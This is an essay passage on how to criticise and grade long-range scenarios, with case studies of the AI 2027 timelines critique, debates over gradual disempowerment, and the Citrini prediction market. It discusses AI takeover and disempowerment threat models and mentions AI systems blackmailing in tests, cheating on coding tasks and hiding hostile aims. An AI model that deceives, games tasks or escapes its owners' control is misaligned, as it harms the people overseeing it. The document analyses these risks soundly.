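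Schwenk reviewed the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. They also cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members had really disagreed before the discussion. An organiser should therefore try to recruit at least one person who thinks the scenario is wrong. (Conflict is no cure-all, since De Dreu and Weingart's own analysis of many studies found that teams with more of it tended to perform worse.)

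It is less clear which method of disagreement is better. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry put them in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and they were more satisfied with it, contrary to the earlier results. All these experiments concern business decisions, so they support asking for disagreement but don't show how many faults a red team would find in a thirty-year scenario.

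### How far critics agree

Academic journals have much more experience of organised criticism, and their reviewers often disagree. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between the manuscripts. At that level, averaging two reviewers' ratings gives a reliability of about 0.51, and it takes six reviewers to pass 0.75. The larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues consider reports of high agreement less credible.

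They also report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17, on a scale where 0 means reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. But kappa can be misleadingly low when reviewers agree on most manuscripts. Suppose two reviewers each reject five manuscripts out of 100, but never the same ones. They agree on 90, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who each rejected 5 percent at random would agree on about 90.5. Partly for this reason, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for other measures. At the German journal it studied, reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject. Their recommendations were not associated with how often other researchers later cited the papers.

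Reviewers of grant applications seem to agree no more closely. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found intraclass correlations of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer. Its own analysis of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders found average correlations between 0.50 and 0.65, but these appear to describe the combined score of several reviewers, which is more reliable than a single score. Only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would achieve little. The researchers expect clearer criteria to help more, though not much more.

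Reviewers also seem to agree least on the questions that matter most. *Structured peer review*, a pilot study at Elsevier journals, compared reviewers' answers to set questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partly 72 percent of the time about flow and structure, compared with 53 percent about whether the data supported the conclusions and 52 percent about the statistics. Two critics of a scenario may likewise agree that it reads well but disagree about whether its steps follow.

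These figures are a good reason not to drop a scenario just because one critic gave it a low score. They are weaker evidence about whether critics find real faults. A hydrologist might give the Leeds story 2 out of 5 because its rainfall figures are wrong, and an accountant might give it 4 but notice that the company could easily afford the repairs. Their scores disagree, but both could be right about the fault they found, so a red team should list the faults it finds instead of giving a score.

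Shala (2015), in *A new path in foresight validation?*, gives criticism a larger role. Nobody can repeat a future scenario like an experiment, so Shala turns to the philosopher Helen Longino, who considers a method of inquiry objective to the degree that it "permits transformative criticism". Longino sets four conditions for such criticism:

- There are recognised places to publish it.
- Critics and authors share some standards.
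- The community's beliefs change in response.
- No set of assumptions dominates because its supporters have political power.

Shala sees the quality criteria of Kuusi and colleagues as a contribution to the shared standards. The four conditions are a good test of whether a community argues well. But a community could meet them all and still agree on something false, so criticism can only partly replace checking scenarios against outcomes.

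### A procedure for attacking a story

A small team could red-team a scenario in a few days, using the following steps.

1. *List the steps.* The team removes the vivid details and writes down each remaining step, with its cause and the actors who carry it out. The authors approve the list before anyone attacks it, so that they can't later say the team attacked a different story.
2. *Attack each step.* Two people attack every step separately and compare notes only afterwards. For each step, they write down why it might fail and what evidence would show this. Someone who finds no fault records that too.
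3. *Write the cheapest way the story fails.* This is the failure that needs the fewest unlikely events. A war that emptied Leeds would end the story about rationing, but so would a regulator who let the company add £10 to each bill to pay for repairs. The regulator is the much cheaper failure, especially if regulators have done the same in other cities.
4. *Let the authors answer.* They can accept an objection and change the story, answer it with evidence, or leave it open and say what would settle it.
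5. *Record what changed.* The record shows each objection, the answer, the revised step and any effect on the ending. If the authors have rewritten twenty sentences but no step, they have improved only the prose.

When critics attack the steps separately, comparing their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults the team missed. Suppose one critic finds eight faults and another finds six, with four on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's faults, so they probably found about half of all the faults. If six is half, the total is about twelve. The two critics found ten between them, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both critics tend to overlook the same faults.

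### The critique of the AI 2027 timeline model

One of several research supplements to AI 2027 forecasts when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models extends the trend in AI systems' time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 80 percent. In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the supplement after reading its code and corresponding with the forecasters.

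The forecasters gave a probability of 45 percent to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for all the doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI systems started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, they would need about 36 extra doublings. Those would take 44 months, and the infinitely many after them would fit into one more month. When a reader put 15 nanoseconds into the forecasters' code, the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

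Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI research had sped up since 2022 by far more than the 3 to 30 percent that one of the forecasters who built it had attributed to AI tools. Readers can see from this conflict, without waiting for 2027, that the model has a fault somewhere.

The forecasters answered first in comments and later at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The table shows what became of the main objections.

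| Objection | Forecasters' answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model gives implausible research speeds | A bug in the code was largely to blame | Conceded |
| One argument for the accelerating curve points the other way | They withdrew it | Conceded |
| The second model's code ignores the curve fitted to benchmark scores | They had adjusted the estimates by judgment and should have made this clearer | Conceded |
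| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | They agreed and apologised | Conceded |
| The write-up left out an important estimate | It was in a table | Met; titotal withdrew the charge |
| Very different curves fit the past data | They agreed, but still think forecasts worth publishing | Conceded |
| The accelerating curve has little support | They gave fuller arguments and would now give it more weight | Left open |
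| People shouldn't base decisions on such a weakly supported model | Intuition with a model is better than intuition alone | Left open |

The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the bug alone would have moved the median arrival date by about nine months. With all the corrections that the two critics prompted, and a few of the forecasters' own, the median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. (These figures use the settings of one forecaster, Eli Lifland.)

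The dispute about the accelerating curve lasted because it was about how horizons would grow, rather than a mistake in the code. The forecasters argue that a system better than people at everything could complete any task a person can, however long it takes the person. Its horizon would be infinite, and an ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity. Titotal doubts that horizons should become infinite, and also doubts that year-long tasks are as easy to learn as the curve requires, since there are far fewer worked examples of them. Past data could not settle this, because no AI system had yet completed such long tasks. Lifland accepted that the choice of this curve was fairly arbitrary.

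In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for sharing code, warning readers about possible errors and letting the forecasters see the critique first. Hundreds of people had commented on AI 2027 before publication, but Lifland said that almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up and that nobody had raised titotal's objections. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes how its author had earlier run the code, distrusted the accelerating curve and switched it off, but missed how strange the curve was and overlooked several other faults.

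The critique damaged the model much more than the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, said that the team had written the story and the supplements in parallel and had used the timelines model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible. Moving the superhuman coder's arrival to 2029 changes the dates, but what AI systems, companies and governments do afterwards could stay the same. Lifland had expected more criticism of those later steps, on which the team had spent far more effort. Titotal did write a rival scenario, "Slopworld", but did not present it as a forecast.

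### The criticism of gradual disempowerment

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues had no code to run. The most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees with much of the paper, including that a culture no longer has to keep people productive once AI does the work, and that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it. Its main objection is that the argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that most people might lose their influence but a few owners and officials would keep theirs, unless the AI systems were misaligned (pursued aims other than those people wanted). The critic guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

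The economic part of this objection is the strongest. If AI systems do all the work, people earn no wages, and the income goes to those who still own companies, land and shares. Competition may force these owners to let AI manage their money without supervision, but it doesn't force them to let the AI keep the profits.

Zvi, a supporter of the paper, noticed the same gap. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi agrees with all six of the paper's core claims but suggests adding a seventh, that AI systems will increasingly act without effective control by their owners, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. Zvi added this after the economist Tyler Cowen objected to the paper, apparently assuming that whoever owns an AI system controls it. Since the step from owning to controlling matters in both a supporter's and an opponent's response, the paper should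 probably explain it explicitly.

One of the paper's authors answered similar objections in a comment thread, but warned that the co-authors might not agree with every answer. A commenter had listed three conditions that would let people keep control: AI systems don't tell egregious lies, they don't get strong rights such as property rights, and there is no all-out global war. The author mostly accepted the conditions but thought people could still lose their influence. The table combines the objections from the thread and the critique, and uses the paper where the author's comments don't cover a point.

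| Objection | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People will own the capital, so the income will go to them | Shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and competition will push them to hand over more decisions | Left open; this doesn't explain how they lose the profits |
| Politicians will stop systems that do obvious harm | They already tolerate some harmful systems, because their incentives discourage change | Partly met |
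| People choose what culture they consume, so harmful ideas will lose | The author didn't see why having a choice would help | Left open |
| The loss may go to other people or to openly hostile AI | The paper should say more about how its thesis relates to AI takeover | Partly conceded |
| Handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people | Aligning each system with its user doesn't align the whole economy or state | Left open |
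| The process is slow, so people can respond when they see it | Each system weakens resistance in the others | Left open |
| The argument needs a concrete story with plausible steps | The author offered general mechanisms | Left open |

The commenter had asked for a story, even a simple, exaggerated one, that ended with AI systems in charge and no group of people benefiting. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* partly supplies one. About twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs and win customers by selling systems that flatter their users and sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own. The customers adopt beliefs that justify using these systems. People who object to the systems start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so they control less and less of the economy. The critic found this version more convincing than expected. It depends on somewhat misaligned AI, but its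 steps are specific enough for other people to criticize.

On another forum, a reader questioned whether gradual disempowerment would be bad, arguing that European aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but many didn't become poorer and most other people gained. Another reader asked what people would have to trade with AI systems that do everything better, and why those systems would obey laws that protect people. They disagreed about whether the scenario's ending should be called a "catastrophe", so a red team should keep this dispute separate from objections to the steps.

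Kulveit replied to critics in general in an essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people look at one part of the problem and assume that the difficulty will be dealt with in another. The complaint has some force against the main critique, which relies on people's wealth to protect their culture, and partly on taxes to protect their wealth, so it needs governments to keep acting for them. However, the critique includes an explicit caveat that its view of culture would change if the arguments about the economy and the state held. Kulveit also complained that thoughtful people flinch from the argument, but this doesn't help in judging it, because anyone can say the same of an opponent, whether or not the opponent is right.

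### Why the equations helped

Titotal could show that the model was at fault by entering a number and checking the output. The forecasters could run the same code, find the bug and measure its effect. But in the exchanges about gradual disempowerment, each side could keep its position by interpreting a word differently. In "people lose influence", "people" may mean most people or everybody, and "control" may mean owning an AI system or understanding what it does.

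This comparison rests on only two cases, and other differences between them may also matter, such as the AI 2027 team's offer of money for corrections. Including equations also leads critics to focus on whatever is easiest to check. Critics examined AI 2027's model much more closely than its story, although an error in the story might have mattered more.

Parts of a verbal argument can become equations as well. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and AI systems own 1 percent, and both earn 10 percent a year. If people spend half of their returns while the AI systems reinvest everything, people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the AI systems' by 10 percent. The two will be equal after about 99 years. If people spend only a tenth of their returns, it takes about 500 years. If AI systems can't own anything, it never happens. The figures are invented, but they turn a vague dispute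 about whether owners stay in charge into questions about property law and saving. They also show that AI systems could overtake people without being better investors. (The calculation doesn't cover owners who keep their wealth but no longer understand or direct what it does.)

### Steps that nobody attacks

Critics often miss assumptions that they share with a scenario's authors. According to Shala, Longino herself admits that value-laden assumptions may stay hidden if a whole community holds them. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly note that very high agreement between reviewers could mean they are too alike to catch what the others miss. In the fish-counting estimate, two such critics would list nearly the same faults, and the organiser would wrongly conclude that hardly any others remained.

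Something like this may have happened with gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the argument but grants that people will no longer earn wages. Zvi expects AI to outcompete people at every kind of work, and the commenter with the three conditions argued about who would own the results. None of the three challenged the first link of the revenue chain, that AI does much of the paid work, although the chain depends on it and the history of automation is evidence against it. They may have been right to accept it, but the lack of a challenge is not evidence for it.

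The red-team record shows such gaps clearly, because a step that nobody has seriously challenged has an empty row. The organiser can then look for someone who thinks that step is false. For the first link, that might be a labour economist who expects people to keep finding paid work however good AI becomes.

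## What can be learned when part of a scenario comes true?

The labour economist and the scenario's authors could also settle part of their argument by waiting. If a scenario gives dates, some of its early claims will come true or fail within a year or two, while its ending stays open. These early results are the closest thing to outcome feedback for a long scenario, but they are easy to misread because a claim can come true without supporting the scenario it came from.

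### How much an early hit is worth

When an early part of a scenario comes true, it supports that scenario only if the rival scenarios made it less likely. Suppose one planner expects Leeds to run out of water and another expects the water company to keep up with demand. Both expect the population to grow, so when it does, the growth is no reason to favor one scenario over the other.

An observation multiplies the odds of one scenario against another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first scenario divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the story about running dry contains ten small claims, about new housing estates, summer hosepipe bans and so on. Each has a 90 percent chance of coming true if the story is right and an 80 percent chance if its rival is. If the claims are independent and all ten come true, the odds of the story against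 its rival rise by a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2.

Now suppose the story also includes the company cancelling its repair programme in year five. The chance of this is 60 percent if the story is right and 10 percent if the rival is right, so a cancellation multiplies the story's odds against its rival by 6. A planner who initially gave the story a 10 percent chance against its rival should move to about 27 percent after the ten small hits, but to 40 percent after the cancellation alone. The cancellation is a discriminating observation, an event that is much more likely under one scenario than under its rivals.

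Misses count too, and for more than people expect. When one of the ten small claims fails, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, so the odds halve, which cancels about six hits. With nine hits and one miss, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4. With eight hits and two misses, they fall to 0.64 of what they were. Eight out of ten is the score people would expect if the rival story were true, even though it would probably look impressive.

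The figure of 3.2 depends on the ten claims being independent. If they all follow from population growth, they are closer to one correct prediction than to ten, so the odds barely change.

When early parts of a story come true, the whole story also becomes more likely, because fewer things can still go wrong. Each link in the ten-link story about Leeds had an 80 percent chance, so the story started with an 11 percent chance. Once three links have come true, its chance is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. That is nearly double, but nobody has learned anything about the other seven links, unless all ten share a cause such as a negligent water company.

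### The record of AI 2027

Few scenarios contain enough precise claims for this kind of check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, made predictive accuracy their aim and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. (They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.)

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, gave the scenario its first grades. It estimated a pace for each of fifteen quantitative predictions, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent.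 OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario had predicted that a leading company would reach that value in June.

The group graded the verbal predictions more loosely and found most of them on pace. Some were easy to get right. For example, the story had companies training their models to follow a written specification, but the group admits that companies were already doing this when the story came out. By the odds rule, a correct prediction of this kind is no evidence for the story.

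Later grades were higher:

| Date in 2026 | What the group graded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | Quantitative predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the story's pace |
| July | Updated evidence | About 75% |
| August | A revised list of predictions | 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging |
| November | How much AI is speeding up AI research | Five months ahead of the story |

Part of the change in grades between February and August may come from grading a different list of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped the old benchmark predictions, on which the story had scored badly, and the old predictions about computing power, on which it had mostly scored well. Dropping claims whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the grades hard to compare. Anyone judging the story as a whole would also want the old misses left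 in.

The November verdict rests largely on one study. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many test results into one score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed.

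Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. This fits the estimate that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew from the study in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. They also estimate that AI 2027 placed this speed-up five months later than it happened. The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They now think an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

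If METR is right, this observation helps distinguish AI 2027 from its rivals, few of which expected anything like it. But the estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that with other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. At 1.1, AI's share of the extra speed would be almost too small to notice. The 80 percent is explicitly a guess. METR's public report also leaves out the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so outsiders can't check one of the more important steps. The finding covers only one part of the scenario, and nobody found that developments in politics or China were also five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

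### How averaging and metrics move the grade

The February figure of 65 percent depended on how the group averaged. The group sorted the predictions into categories, averaged within each category, and then averaged across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Without the categories, the fifteen predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

The gap arises because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those seven had an average pace of 90 percent, and that the other eight, two in each of four categories, averaged 62. The mean over predictions is then 75 percent, but the mean over categories is about 68, because computing power is now one voice in five. AI Futures Project preferred categories on the grounds that most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and tests of AI ability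 measure that more directly. This seems a good reason. It would be a better one if the group had written it down in April 2025, before it knew which method would give the higher grade. (In fairness, it chose the lower.)

The choice matters to anyone using the story to plan. AI 2027's rapid acceleration begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027. At 84 percent it would begin in May 2027, and at 58 percent in April 2028, so the same fifteen results give start dates almost a year apart. The group thought the date from its own simple calculation was too early, because it expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and moved the start to the middle of 2028.

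Checking a prediction can also require a judgment about what the scenario predicted. METR's measure of AI systems' time horizon on coding tasks was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the team had shared, which contained an error. Even people who agree about what AI systems can do could therefore conclude that progress was on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which curve they treat as the prediction.

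AI Futures Project graded "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software, as far behind the story's forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. It wrote the story before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a comment on the grading, the group called this grade arguably too harsh. The story was wrong about its starting point, which is a real error but a different one from misjudging the speed of change.

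In November, a different metric supported the opposite conclusion to METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that their AI systems complete in work inside the companies, at an 80 percent success rate. AI 2027's curve was more than 110 times higher than either company's figure. The curve was a forecast of METR's test results, so Naam's data don't show that it was wrong. But they are relevant to the later part of the scenario, in which AI systems have to do research in a real company, where tasks are messier than on a test.

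### What did the rivals expect?

We can't tell from a pace of 65 percent whether AI 2027 was a good forecast without comparing it with other people's forecasts. The individual items are more useful for this comparison than the average. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 to be 88 percent, and it was 81. They were too optimistic, as AI 2027 was, so the benchmark miss does little to favour them over AI 2027. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while AI 2027 came close on OpenAI's revenue. Revenue therefore distinguishes AI 2027 from the survey forecasts much better than the benchmark does, although a plain average gives both items the same weight.

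Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions of AI progress over eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it. A story that moves at about 1.5 times the real pace (1 ÷ 0.65) is closer to the truth than a forecast that moves at half the real pace, but its dates are still wrong.

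A single average for pace also hides errors that have nothing to do with speed. An average of 65 percent could mean that every prediction is running at 65 percent, in which case the story may be right but early, or that half are at 130 percent and half are at zero, in which case the world is on a different path. AI 2027 contains some errors of the second kind. It has one company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, while the group put the real lead at zero to two months. It also has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by August 2026, which had not happened as far as the group could tell. Both errors matter because much of the later plot concerns a single leading company racing a single Chinese rival.

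The group first asks whether events are "roughly on track" and estimates the pace only if they are. Nobody has said how many errors in the scenario's plot would make the answer no.

### Who should do the grading?

Knowing what they meant helps authors grade their own predictions, but they also have a reputation to protect. AI 2027 had stated that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as Microsoft's chatbot threatening its users in 2023. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project called this a potential counterexample but left the matter unclear, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and Grok's was only partly prompted. In August, the group's biggest error was on how much the public cares about AI. It wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more salient even though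 the survey it had chosen showed no change. It may well be right, but a hostile grader would have recorded a miss.

Self-grading matters more here because the grades influence later forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his forecasts a month earlier, partly because events seemed to be moving at 75 percent of the pace in AI 2027. A generous grade would therefore make him more confident in the same scenario when he next forecasts. However, the group published all its quantitative grades in a spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the averages.

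Outsiders also have difficulty scoring a scenario, because the same results can fairly be summarized by very different figures. A reader with no ties to the group has sorted 53 of the story's predictions by status, with the evidence for and against each one. About a year after publication, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The 27 that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51 percent of all 53 predictions, but 87 percent of the 31 that remain when the "emerging" and untestable ones are excluded.

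FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists resemblances between the story and the news. The forecasting company had been the most sceptical contributor to the original timelines forecast, and it found the number of parallels unnerving. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported something very similar about its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious security flaws.

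Other resemblances are looser. The story has "AI safety sympathizers" sidelined or fired in 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the American government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Both involve hostility to people who worry about safety. But in the story individuals lose influence inside a company close to the government, while the real government acted against a whole company, so someone looking for a miss could have cited the same event.

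FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they came. A list of parallels chosen after the event is also flawed because nobody has counted the passages with no parallel. FutureSearch did note one large absence, China. It moved its own forecast for AI systems that outdo the best programmers only from 2032 to 2031, which seems about right for evidence of this quality.

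Several people have also graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. An audit after one year found its figures on the growth of computing power and algorithms roughly supported. A scorecard at the two-year mark divided the essay into eight predictions and rated three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It listed as the clearest miss the prediction that freely available models would fall behind, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. An evaluation three months earlier had instead chosen the prediction that an AI company would earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, when the most generous figure was $60 billion. After a reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't so bad, the evaluator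 softened the wording.

The dispute about freely available models was over what the essay had predicted. The narrow reading was that the very best models would stay private, which they have, and the broad reading was that private companies' secrets would give America a lasting advantage. The grader chose the broad reading because the essay's advice about guarding those secrets depends on it. For any scenario, it is sensible to grade the version of a claim that the later steps need.

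The same grader stated in advance that a gap of more than about eighteen months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. Other graders can easily do the same, and doing so makes it much harder to change the standard later. Getting an independent second opinion is harder than it looks. Both of the 2026 graders relied on the same AI model, Claude, for much of their evidence, so agreement between them would have counted for less than agreement between two people working separately.

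### Scenarios that part late

The best-known older case is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to explore the following century. In several of the model's runs, growth ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared about half a century of data with four scenarios from the same line of research. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology limits the damage and output declines without collapsing.

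The two scenarios that fit best both have growth stopping at around the same time, so decades of good fit can't show which is right. On whether civilisation will collapse, the data give a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even the scenario that fitted worst, in which people deliberately stabilise the economy and population, was often not far from the data. According to Herrington, the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020. Earlier comparisons by another researcher had favoured a scenario that ends in collapse because resources run out, but it was no longer among the best two. When several curves run close together, a few more years of data or a better measure of pollution can change which one seems to fit best.

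AI 2027 may be in a similar position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but denies that it supports the scenario's ending. Many people who expect slower progress agree that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that the automated researchers will soon produce systems that outdo human experts at nearly everything, because that may need data from outside AI companies that is slow to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research. If both camps expected that, the finding doesn't support either camp's view of what happens next.

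Some sceptics didn't expect the first step so soon, and they should change their minds about it. AI 2027's odds have to be calculated separately against each rival view. Suppose a speed-up this large by late 2026 had a 30 percent chance under AI 2027, 5 percent under the view that AI would be of little help to researchers, and 20 percent under the view that it would help a lot and then stall. Observing the speed-up would multiply AI 2027's odds by 6 against the first rival and by 1.5 against the second. Anyone who compared AI 2027 only with the first rival would greatly overestimate how much the speed-up supports it.

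Before grading begins, a critic can find the first date at which two scenarios lead to different expectations. Suppose Leeds runs out of water in one scenario and pipes it from Northumberland in another. The two may look the same for twelve years, until the water company in the second applies for permission to dig. The critic can watch for that application instead of another year of population figures, which would fit both scenarios.

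### Theories that are silent about the present

Critics sometimes complain that a scenario has no such early date. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with aims very different from ours and will kill everyone in pursuit of them once they are powerful enough. The three critics are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company whose work they say other people think will destroy the world.

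Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a theory supported by evidence that already exists, and don't need to see a murderous superintelligence before believing in one. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it leads to predictions only about future superintelligent systems. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations the systems never met in training, yet they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. The critics answer that one could dismiss any evidence this way. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

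S.K., in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, objects that no current system could take over or survive without people, so even one with hostile aims would have no reason to try. A reader of a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues similarly that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, and adds that logical arguments are evidence too.

The two sides disagree about how likely it is that hostile systems would have revealed their hostility by now. If the chance is 50 percent, say, the absence of any such sign should halve the odds that the theory is true. If a weak but hostile system would nearly always behave well, the absence of signs should barely change the odds. S.K.'s reply succeeds as a defence on the second assumption, but then the good behaviour of present systems can't support the theory either, and its defenders have to base their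 confidence on the argument alone.

Both sides also cite the same bad behaviour as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory would lead one to expect cases such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and the MechaHitler episode. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people blackmail and cheat too, so these cases fit a theory in which AI systems copy human vices. S.K. adds a case that looks less human, a fascination with spirals that appeared in several chatbots. Nobody in this exchange had written down beforehand how likely each behaviour was under each theory, which makes it easy for everyone to find support. They could still write down such estimates for the next generation of models.

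Yudkowsky has answered complaints of this kind by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it. This is sometimes true. We can predict that an ice cube left in a warm kitchen will melt without knowing its exact shape after ten minutes, but we should still expect it to be smaller by then. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a statement by the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes the same point about climate forecasts. A forecast for 2100 needn't include tomorrow's weather, but it almost always includes something about 2040 and 2070, and it would be suspicious if it didn't.

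It is fair to want early predictions from the theory that powerful AI will turn out badly, but the theory may still be true without them. The opposite theory, that powerful AI will turn out fine, is equally untested if it leads to the same expectations about today's systems. In that case, neither side can reasonably cite those systems as confirmation.

### What the Citrini market would settle

A prediction market seems to avoid these problems because its rules fix in advance what counts as the scenario coming true. On the exchange Kalshi, people can bet on whether "the Citrini scenario" will happen before July 2028. The market opened on February 25, 2026, within days of the memo. Traders first put the chance at around 10 percent, and by March at just over 30 percent. In June it was still 29 percent, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026).

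Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reproduces the rules of a bet that pays out if official releases show at least three of five conditions by the deadline. None of the conditions is about AI. A simple way to check the rules is to apply them to the financial crisis of 2007–09, which had nothing to do with AI.

| Condition | Would the 2007–09 crisis have met it? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | No, but it reached 10.0% |
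| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract was issued | Yes, for a contract issued in mid-2007 |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in at least one of six named cities | Yes |
| Labour's share of national income below 50% | No |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Yes |

A contract with these rules would have paid out if it had been issued in mid-2007. A "yes" in 2028 would therefore show that the American economy was in serious trouble, but not whether Citrini's displacement spiral was the cause. Kalshi describes the whole spiral when explaining the scenario, but doesn't include it in the contract's conditions. The price of 30 percent is therefore an estimate for a broad class of crises that includes Citrini's. It could be too high even for that class if some traders buy the contract as insurance against a crash.

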